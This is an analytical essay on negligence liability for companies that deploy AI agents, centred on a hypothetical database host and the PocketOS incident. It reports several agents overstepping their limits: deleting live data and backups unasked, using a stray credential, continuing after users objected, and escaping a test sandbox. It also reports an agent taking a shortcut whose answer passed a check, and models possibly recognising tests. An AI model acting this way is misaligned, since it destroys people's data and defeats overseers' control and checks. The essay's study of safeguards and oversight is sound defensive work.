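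Three METR researchers reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

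The review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company removed nothing. METR has made related criticisms of another part of Anthropic's reports, on the danger of AI automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

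These reviews were about catastrophes, and a negligence case would usually be about something much smaller. But a deployer can also be right to launch a system for reasons it has not established. That will sometimes defeat a negligence claim, because if proper testing would have supported the launch, the company's failure to test did not cause the loss.

Why a system is safe still matters. If the main reason is that the model is not capable of much harm, a stronger model may remove that protection. The hosting company might note, for example, that its agent has never stopped a backup job. It should find out whether the agent lacks permission to do so or has never worked out how, because in the second case the next upgrade could make the agent able to do it.

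### A safety case for the hosting company

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author starts with one overall claim, divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and states what could prove them wrong.

Anthropic's report has much of this structure. Its section on misalignment contains eight numbered claims. One is that undetected severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, including one about its experience with earlier models and one about its alignment tests. Another of the eight is that if this is wrong, Anthropic would still be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

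The hosting company's version could fit on two pages. Suppose its overall claim, again with invented figures, is that the agent can handle 8,000 storage tasks a year with an expected loss from wrongful deletion of no more than $40,000.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a live database on no more than 1 task in 1,000 | 3,000 clean tests on different past jobs, including renamed databases and sites down for maintenance | A new type of customer, or an agent that behaves differently in tests |
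| The company fails to restore a deleted database no more than 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000 deliberate deletions of test databases, all restored | Live databases much larger than the test ones |
| The two failures are unrelated | The agent has no access to the backup system | Credentials that turn out to work on both systems |
| The case still describes the system in use | Retests after every change of model or settings, and a monthly count of tasks | A model change that the supplier does not announce |

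The first two claims together allow one permanent loss in a million tasks. The expected loss is therefore

8,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × $5,000,000 = $40,000 a year.

Testing the system end to end would have required about 3 million clean trials to support a rate of one in a million. Splitting the claim in two reduced this to 6,000, though multiplying two upper bounds gives only a rough answer.

The saving depends entirely on the third claim, that the two failures are independent. If an agent stops a backup job to get at a locked file and then deletes the wrong database, it has caused both failures, and the company can no longer multiply their probabilities. The case therefore depends more on limiting the agent's permissions than on understanding the agent. Also, 3,000 clean trials of the restore system (the second claim) are stronger evidence than 3,000 clean trials of the agent (the first),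 because the restore system is ordinary software that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Safety cases have an obvious weakness because the people who write them usually want to launch. METR's reviews are useful because METR had no product to launch. A small hosting company cannot expect METR to review its case, but it can give the two pages to an engineer who had no part in the project and ask for the best argument against them. A case that nobody has challenged is good evidence of what the company believed on that date, but it does little to show that the belief was reasonable.

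### The incentive not to look

Every one of these records can be used against the company that made it. Suppose the agent deletes two live databases with misleading names during the 3,000 tests, and the engineer writes this down. If a customer later loses a database in the same way, that note will be the customer's best evidence, while a rival that never ran tests would have no such note to be used against it.

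People cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, and the parties who could discover it with time and resources have the least incentive to try. Rane calls this the foreseeability paradox. To change the incentive, Rane would have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant possibility of harming people. Those who create or use a model could rebut these presumptions with evidence, such as published analyses of its behaviour or independent tests on a representative sample of its real uses. A company that had looked for problems would then be safer in court than one that had not.

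Rane focuses mainly on developers and thinks ordinary consumers should not have to foresee what an AI system will do. The hosting company falls between the two. It did not make the model, but it has engineers and a stock of past jobs, so it can test the agent in a way a consumer cannot.

System cards and Anthropic's risk reports are analyses of how AI systems could go wrong, so Rane goes too far in claiming that the main developers publish none. A fairer complaint would be that developers choose what to test and how much of the results to release. The second presumption also looks too broad. An agent that maintains a clinic's drug records could harm a patient, but so could the engineers it replaces. If the engineers made more errors, a presumption against the agent would be a mistake.

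Negligence law partly resolves the paradox, because courts consider what a company should have known as well as what it did know. If a reasonable database host would have read the system card and tested the agent on renamed databases, a court can treat the company as if it knew what those steps would have revealed. Deliberate ignorance can also look worse than an honest mistake, as it did in *Mata v. Avianca*.

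That answer works for failures that ordinary testing would have found, but it works badly for rare ones, because the customer must also prove causation. Suppose a reasonable company would have run 1,000 tests and the hosting company ran none. If the agent destroys a database once in 200,000 tasks, those tests would have had about a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem. The customer could prove that the company was careless not to test and still fail to prove that testing would have made a difference. A company that tested more diligently, found the failure and did nothing would be in a much worse position.

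In many American states, a jury can also award punitive damages, an extra sum to punish the defendant, against a company that consciously disregarded a known danger. Merely failing to discover the danger is seldom enough for such an award.

Companies therefore have a real incentive not to look for failures, but it is weaker than it first appears because they decide what happens after a test. If the company changes the agent a day after writing the note about the two deleted databases, so that it can no longer delete anything with active customers, the note and the record of that change are about the best evidence of care the company could have. A failure that the company finds but cannot fix cheaply is harder to handle. Carrying on may be reasonable under the Hand formula, and the company should write down why. But jurors will read that memo knowing that the database is gone, and some companies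 will decide they are better off not writing it.

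## How can a company show that it limited what the system could do?

A company that cannot fix a failure in its agent can still limit the damage by restricting the agent's access, for example by removing its permission to delete data. These limits matter in a negligence case because they work whether or not anyone predicted the mistake.

Limits are also easier to prove than good behaviour. To show that its agent errs no more than once in 200,000 tasks, the company would need about 600,000 tests without an error. A permission system is ordinary software that handles the same request the same way each time, so if it blocks one attempt to delete a dummy database, that is good evidence that it would block an attempt to delete a real one.

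IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its *autonomy*, which is its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. By restricting the action-space, a company can reduce the harm a bad plan can do while leaving the agent free to plan. The framework recommends setting these boundaries at the planning stage, and distinguishes between letting an agent read data and letting it change data. The hosting company's agent might be allowed to read storage figures for every customer but to change only the database named in its current task.

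### Six limits for the hosting company

| Limit | Harm it prevents | Main cost | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum permissions | Damage to anything outside the task | Engineers' time, and tasks that stop for lack of access | The agent's access settings, and a log of refused requests |
| Separate test and live systems | A mistake in test work that reaches customers' data | A second set of systems to maintain | A failed attempt to reach the live system from the test one |
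| Short-lived credentials | Use of an old key for a new purpose | Long jobs that stop when a key expires | Expiry times, and regular searches for forgotten keys |
| Spending and rate limits | One mistake repeated many times | Slower work on large legitimate jobs | The setting, and a test in which it stopped the agent |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss before anyone notices | Storage for data awaiting deletion | Test deletions that staff reversed |
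| Backups the agent cannot reach | Loss of every copy at once | More storage, and time for practice restores | Dated restores, and an access list without the agent on it |

Minimum permissions, separate systems and short-lived credentials mainly reduce the probability of an accident (P in the Hand formula). The other three measures reduce the loss (L) if one happens.

Rate limits matter more for agents than for engineers because agents work faster. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A cap of 100 deleted files a minute would have limited the loss in that time to fewer than 200 files, if it counted files rather than commands. However, a rate limit doesn't help when a single deletion is enough to cause a disaster.

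### The PocketOS deletion

That happened on Friday, April 24, 2026, to PocketOS, a small company that provides booking management software to car-rental businesses. Like the imaginary hosting company, PocketOS kept other businesses' data and used an agent to work on its systems. It rented its infrastructure from Railway, a cloud provider.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated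 to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete live data. One command deleted the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume in nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of them. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, and that Crane announced this on April 27. The lasting harm was therefore the outage and the work it caused.

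Much of the press coverage focused on a "confession" in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like other models' explanations of themselves, that text is weak evidence of why the agent acted. *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, ServiceNow's interview with Crane, advises readers to ask for the session logs instead. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents.

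### Who could have prevented the loss

Priebe, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, writes in *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* (2026) that the missing safeguards are established security principles that "predate AI agents by decades". Companies also had a recent warning about agents in particular, when an agent run by the coding platform Replit deleted data from a customer's live database in July 2025. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases (Fortune, 2025).

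| Safeguard | Known by April 2026? | Cheap? | Would it have prevented the loss? | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping keys out of files the agent could read | Yes | Yes | Very probably | PocketOS |
| A token that could only manage domains | Yes, in principle | Yes for PocketOS, if Railway offered one | Yes | Disputed |
| Credentials that do not work on both staging and live systems | Yes | Probably | Yes | PocketOS and Railway |
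| A delay before deletions made through Railway's API | Yes | Apparently | Nearly all of it | Railway |
| A recent backup held elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Most of the outage, though not the deletion | PocketOS |
| A block on destructive commands in the coding tool | Yes | Unclear | Possibly | Cursor's maker, Anysphere |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by action, environment or resource, and that nothing warned PocketOS how much this one could do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab answers that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

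Both accounts can be largely right, because the narrower tokens limit where they can be used, and Crane's main complaint is about what a token can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live system, a token confined to that system might still have been able to delete the live database. The finer permissions Railway offered were for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

Some critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. This is a weak defence to negligence. A company that lets an agent search its files has in practice given it every working key in them, and looking for stray keys takes little effort. PocketOS could argue more convincingly that it had no reason to treat a key for web domains as dangerous. A jury might accept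 that, or might think that a company holding other people's data should find out what a key can do before leaving it in a file.

Railway's weakest point is that it had no delay on deletions made through its API, the interface through which other software gives it commands. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway explains that automated scripts had long relied on the API to act at once, and that the agent's request had a valid token. That is a real argument about the burden of the precaution, but Railway extended the delay to the API within days of the accident.

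The rules of evidence restrict the use of that repair, but a claimant would not need it, because Railway had already built the delay and explained its purpose. In an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, Abdelwahab blamed accidental deletions on tools rather than on users' lack of skill. Railway also knew that the delay did not cover the API. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the API. In that customer's forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee quoted the company's documentation and explained that the API "bypasses this safeguard".

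Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems. Crane says a member of Cursor's team admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent. That admission could hurt Anysphere by suggesting it knew its restrictions could fail, but it could also hurt PocketOS by showing that it had a public reason not to depend on them. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

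The case against PocketOS is strongest on the backup. It would have been the cheapest protection against a wide range of accidents, including ones that don't involve AI, and PocketOS could have arranged it alone. Crane says Railway buried the fact that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. But a company whose customers cannot operate without its data could be expected to look for that fact, or to try restoring from a backup.

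### Limits on paper and limits that work

PocketOS had a written limit in its project rules, which prohibited the agent from guessing. The agent also had an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. IMDA's framework distinguishes such "prompt-layer" controls from structural ones. An instruction in a prompt works only if the model follows it, whereas an access token without deletion rights prevents deletion even if the model tries it. After the accident, Crane called prompt instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

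In court, a written rule can even hurt the company that wrote it. PocketOS could hardly claim that destructive commands were unforeseeable when its agent had instructions against them. It would have to argue that it knew of the danger and took a precaution that competent people thought adequate, as the anaesthetist did in *Roe*. That argument was difficult to make for a prompt by April 2026, because users had already reported agents ignoring explicit instructions to stop.

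A structural limit can also be weaker than it looks. Railway's 48-hour delay worked on its website, but the agent used the API, which had no delay. When Crane reported the deletion publicly, Railway's chief executive replied that it shouldn't have been possible and that "We have evals for this", meaning tests, without explaining what the tests covered.

The hosting company should therefore test a limit on every route its agent could take. In a morning, an engineer can set up a dummy customer, use the agent's own credentials to request a deletion through each tool the agent has, and save the refusals with the date. A jury would find those records much more persuasive than a policy document that says "the agent may not delete live data."

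The engineer should also test different kinds of destruction, because a delay on deleting databases may not protect against an agent that empties one. Railway's forum has a thread called *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, from a customer who had wiped the contents of a live database without deleting the volume that held it. The customer asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received and was told that these were "two very different scenarios".

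Backups need the same treatment. PocketOS had a backup, but it was three months old. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running a newer model, Claude Opus 5, confused a live system with a test one and destroyed a database, and that the backups saved only part of the data. A practice restore would reveal either problem, because the engineer would see which records were missing.

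ServiceNow proposes a useful test of whether a company that has had an accident can show on screen that the same behaviour would now be blocked. A company could also run this test before it has an accident, using someone else's. The hosting company could recreate the PocketOS deletion from the published facts, using dummy data, and keep the result. If a customer later sued, that record would show that the company had read about the danger and checked its own exposure.

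### A stronger model behind the same limits

A limit on an AI agent can weaken when the company upgrades the model, even if a review of the settings before and after would show no change. For example, a credential with broad permissions, left in a forgotten file, poses little danger while the agent stops at the first error message. It becomes a serious danger once the company installs a model that looks for another way to finish the task.

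Some limits hold only because the agent has never looked in a certain place or tried a certain tool, and the company should replace these with real restrictions. A limit that another system enforces is much more robust, but it may still have a flaw that only a more capable model would find, as OpenAI learned when its agents got out of an isolated test environment in July. The hosting company should therefore have several limits that do not all fail together, and in particular backups that the agent cannot access with any credential it can reach.

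Companies still need to limit what a system can do when they use a better model. The July accident involved Claude Opus 5, which was newer than the model that deleted PocketOS's data, but the two accidents were of much the same kind.

In the May 2026 version of its framework, IMDA added recommendations on managing changes, partly because a small change can have an outsized effect in a complex system. IMDA also advises organisations to roll agents out gradually. A reasonable routine for the hosting company after each change of model would be to repeat the refused requests, search again for stray keys and set lower caps for the first few weeks. The routine takes perhaps a day of an engineer's time, so a company that skipped it would struggle to argue that the burden was too great.

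A company benefits from reading its log of refused requests as well as keeping it. Suppose it replaces its agent and refusals rise from two a month to forty. No harm has occurred, but the limits are now blocking actions that the old agent rarely attempted, so if a limit fails, an accident is much more likely than before. A company that noticed this and tightened its other limits would have excellent evidence of care. If it never read the log, a customer's lawyer could use the log as evidence against it.

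### What tighter limits cost

Limiting an agent's access makes it safer but less useful, and no company would pay for an agent with no access to anything. Negligence law requires reasonable precautions rather than all possible ones, so lost usefulness counts as part of the burden of a precaution (B).

An engineer can list in advance the access a fixed script needs, but an agent's needs are harder to specify because it works out its steps as it goes. The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls that includes *least privilege*, which means granting only the minimum permissions needed. Tech Jack Solutions, a commentary site, points out that the catalogue's access rules are written for a human asking for access, and that NIST would need to define least privilege for a system whose task determines its access while it runs. IMDA notes that the problem is greater for agents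 that operate a whole computer through its screen and keyboard, since they can do anything a person could do on it.

A company can often give an agent enough access to do its job without giving it full access. The hosting company's agent has to remove databases to free storage. Instead of the right to delete them, it could have the right to move them to a holding area, where a simple script deletes each one after a week. This delays freeing the storage by a week, but gives the shop that week to notice that its site is down. An agent that cannot do anything irreversible also needs less oversight, and IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent's work impractical at scale.

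Very tight limits can also lead staff to grant too much access. If the agent stops ten times a day for lack of access, a busy engineer may give it a key with access to everything. The PocketOS token is a mild example. By Railway's account, customers who created a token in the easiest way got one that could do more than they needed. A looser limit that staff keep to is therefore better evidence than a tight one they routinely bypass.

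A company also does not need every safeguard that would be worth buying on its own. The hosting company's expected loss was $200,000 with the new agent and 8,000 tasks a year, so a $40,000 review system that removed 90% of that loss was clearly worthwhile. Suppose that separate backups would cost $12,000 a year and let the company recover from 95% of wrongful deletions.

| Safeguards | Yearly cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
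|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Review system only | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Backups only | $12,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| Both | $52,000 | $1,000 | $53,000 |

Once the company has the backups, the review system would save only another $9,000 a year, far less than its price, so under the Hand formula the company is not careless to do without it. But a company that already had the review system should still buy the backups, because they would save $19,000 and cost $12,000.

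This calculation assumes that the agent cannot damage the backups and that a customer whose database is restored loses nothing. The second assumption failed in the PocketOS accident, where the rental businesses went without their records for a busy Saturday even though the data was later recovered. At the new agent's error rate, the review system would be worth adding only if an outage cost at least about $860,000. A loss that large is implausible for a small online shop but not for a hospital.

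Official guidance is more cautious than the Hand formula. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, the guidance tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. The Hand formula instead gives equal weight to a dollar of lost efficiency and a dollar of expected harm. Whatever legal force the guidance has, both approaches call for the cheapest limits, such as keeping at least one recent backup where the agent cannot delete it.

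## How can a company show that human oversight worked?

Permissions can keep an agent away from data it never needs, but the hosting company's agent has to delete databases to do its job. For actions like that, a company will usually say a person was supervising. After an accident, the customer's lawyer will ask what that person could see and whether they could have stopped the agent.

### Before, during and after

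| When the person checks | Harm they can still prevent | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action, by approving it | All the harm from that action | The request hides its effect, or the person approves out of habit |
| During the work, by watching it | The rest of a long or repeated mistake | The agent does the damage faster than a person can react |
| Afterwards, by reviewing it | A repeat, and any loss the company can still reverse | The action was irreversible |

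The faster an agent acts, the less damage a person monitoring it can prevent. One coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, so someone who stopped it after 20 seconds would have saved about four-fifths of them. At PocketOS, an agent destroyed the live database and its backups with one command, so nobody could have stopped it partway through. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of 152 incidents, notes that an agent's many steps could in principle leave time to intervene, but that in these incidents the window "closed before anyone could use it". In 25 of the 42 cases where intervention failed with less autonomous agents, the user objected and the agent carried on or did something worse.

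How useful it is to review an agent's actions afterwards depends on the company's other precautions. An engineer who reads the list of removed databases every other day can restore any of them if the agent can only move databases to a holding area for a week, but not if it deletes them immediately.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would count only some of this as oversight. They use *control* for technical and operational measures taken before or during the agent's work to prevent failures, such as approving a deletion. They use *oversight* for management, governance and review after the event, such as reading last week's log. Oversight aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid future ones.

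The difference between reviewing an agent's actions and controlling them matters in a negligence case, though most people call both "oversight". A company that only reads logs, however carefully, has nothing that would have stopped the agent's first deletion. Manheim and Homewood write that oversight prevents harm only by leading to some kind of control, for example when a reviewer notices a near miss and removes the agent's delete rights.

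### What a supervisor needs

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The supervisor must know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Passi and Singh observe that the companies building agents concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

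To oversee the agent, the engineer who approves deletions at the hosting company needs information, competence, time, and the authority to stop it. Alerts also need to reach someone who acts on them.

Approval requests often lack the information reviewers need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. The hosting company's request should name the customer and the database, and state when anyone last connected to it and whether a recent backup exists.

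Giving supervisors more information can make oversight harder. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, and a supervisor would have had to read them all to check the reasoning. Explanations do not reliably help either. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, they sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice.

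*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it, a problem Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. For example, an engineer who has not moved a database by hand for two years may forget that colleagues rename databases when they move them. Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep their practical skills in use.

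Authority means the engineer can stop a job and revoke the agent's credentials without first finding a manager. The person who receives an alert also has to understand it. OpenAI showed why in June, when its staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

### The approval load

Suppose each of the agent's 8,000 tasks a year takes 12 actions, and an engineer spends 30 seconds approving each one.

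8,000 × 12 = 96,000 approvals a year

96,000 × 30 seconds = 800 hours a year

Over 250 working days, that is 384 requests a day. Suppose 2% of the actions are irreversible, and the engineer approves only those but spends five minutes on each.

96,000 × 2% = 1,920 approvals a year

1,920 × 5 minutes = 160 hours a year

The company now spends a fifth as much time, and each decision gets ten times as much attention. The 2% is an assumption, but it is probably not too low. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of almost a million sampled actions appeared irreversible. However, Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and a database agent deletes things more often than most agents do.

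At $100 an hour, having an engineer approve every action costs $80,000 a year, and having the engineer approve only the irreversible ones costs $16,000. Without other safeguards, the expected loss is $200,000, so reviewing every action is worth the money only if the engineer catches more than 40% of destructive errors, compared with 8% for reviewing only irreversible actions. Once the company has separate backups, neither kind of review pays for itself unless outages are expensive.

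The errors are also rare. At a rate of one destructive error per 200,000 tasks, the company would expect one every 25 years. An engineer who reviewed every request would see about 2.4 million harmless requests for each harmful one. Even with the narrower review, the engineer would see about 48,000 harmless requests for each harmful one.

### How readily people approve

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

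| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the second group wrong. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not carry over directly to a clinic.

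In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped. Twelve of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet without being asked to. The 34 spent an average of 142 seconds in total on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each, and still felt in control.

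Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Another group wrote standing rules in advance and did worse. Four-fifths of their rules required the agent to ask each time, and when it asked about the unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds.

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the hosting company's engineer spent 30 seconds on each request, they would reach the fiftieth in 25 minutes.

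Real engineers may do better, because the testers had no data of their own at risk and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their own work. Many participants in the other studies were online workers with no stake in the answer.

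Data from real use also suggest that people approve out of habit. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In its February data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible way to supervise work that is easy to undo.

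Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have led them both to hear of more incidents and to approve more freely. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly more careful about approving its actions. A company therefore cannot assume that circulating a warning, or hiring conscientious engineers, will ensure that actions are reviewed closely.

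People pay attention to some approval requests. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined how people supervise agents on manipulative websites. Participants almost always checked an action when the system explicitly asked them to at an important moment, such as before placing an order. Both findings support asking for a few well-chosen approvals rather than hundreds of routine ones.

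### The oversight fallacy

Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in the loop does not by itself make an agent safe. An agent turns a goal into a plan and then into actions, and it can make mistakes at either step. Better agents fail less often, but they can be harder to supervise because people stop expecting trouble. A pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. They conclude that supervising an agent cannot be left to its user. The companies that build agents must make the agents' work possible to inspect, and deployers must provide the staff, time and authority to supervise them.

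Their evidence includes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The researchers expected it to calculate an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. The hosting company could make the same mistake if it checked only that the agent had freed the storage it was asked to free.

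*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced plausible but faulty code. Participants often missed the faults while feeling very confident. They ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, or found the evidence and misread it. They readily noticed that something was wrong when the fault made a test visibly fail. This experiment comes from one laboratory, so it gives only narrow support for a general claim.

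Human review may still be useful, since the people who rejected 39% of plans were exercising some judgment and the experiments mostly tested review under poor conditions. But the argument does mean that the company has to explain why its own arrangement works. Manheim and Homewood likewise write that merely stating there is a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision. They would have the company record which risks each method of supervision addresses, what the person does and when, what conditions the method depends on, how it could fail, and when someone will review it.

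### A supervisor who is there to take the blame

Passi and Singh warn that badly supported supervisors become "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. These supervisors take the blame for failures they could not have prevented, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. If the hosting company's engineer approved 384 requests on the day of the accident, the log will record her name beside the request that caused it, but not that she had 30 seconds to decide and saw only a command.

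Blaming her would not usually defeat the shop's claim, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work. But it would damage her reputation, and she might lose her job. Legal duties to provide human oversight, such as those in the EU's AI Act, could make the problem worse if companies responded by appointing someone without giving them the means to do the work.

The worry is more serious when the supervisor is the customer. Suppose the hosting company emails the shop's manager a request to approve the "cleanup of unused volumes", and she clicks yes. She could not have known that one of the volumes held her live database. The company may later argue that the shop agreed to the deletion, but her click is little evidence that anyone took care.

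A fair test is whether an attentive person in the supervisor's position, with the same information and workload, would probably have caught the mistake. If not, the company was careless in how it designed the job.

### Evidence that oversight worked

An approval log proves only that somebody clicked "approve". Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between feeling vigilant, behaving as if one is checking, and finding the problem. A log can show, at most, that a reviewer behaved as if they were checking. A high approval rate is also ambiguous, because nearly all of the hosting company's requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

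| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, and the share that reviewers caught | Whether reviewers notice dangerous requests | The planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Response times | Whether someone can act before the damage is done | Quick approvals may mean that nobody read the request |
| Refusals and stops, with reasons | Reviewers use their authority, and the agent obeys | A low number may mean few bad requests or little attention |
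| Reviewers' hours compared with the volume of requests | Reviewers had time to do the job | Other work takes up the hours |

Planted errors are the best of these because they measure how often reviewers catch errors, which is what the company needs to prove. The hosting company could add 100 fake requests a year to its 1,920 real ones, which would take about eight hours. As in Anthropic's study, approving a fake request would have no effect on any real system. If the engineers caught 90 of the 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 82% and 95%. If they caught 18 of 20, which is also 90%, the range would be 68% to 99%.

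The fake requests that a company plants to test its reviewers have to resemble the real dangerous ones. An obviously harmful request, such as one to wipe every customer's data, would test very little. A better test would be a request to delete a live database that looks unused because its name ends in "old" and it showed no connections during the nightly maintenance. The company can tell reviewers that it plants fake requests, but not when.

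The share of errors that reviewers catch also matters for causation. Suppose the company had no reviewer and the shop argues that it should have had one. If reviewers at similar companies catch only 14% of such errors, the shop will struggle to prove that a reviewer would have saved its database. The same figure weakens the defense of a company that relied on a reviewer as its main precaution.

A company should judge its response time against how quickly the agent can do lasting harm. Stopping the agent four minutes after an alert is excellent if deleted databases can be restored for a week, but too late if the agent can permanently destroy one in nine seconds. The company should measure this time in unannounced drills, including one at night, and confirm that the agent stops.

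A company needs to record what an agent does after a person refuses one of its commands, because the agent may try another way to do the same thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users specify whether they are rejecting a single action or a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since people may be tired. An engineer's approval of the last 50 deletions, for example, may reflect fatigue, so it shouldn't lead the system to approve later ones automatically.

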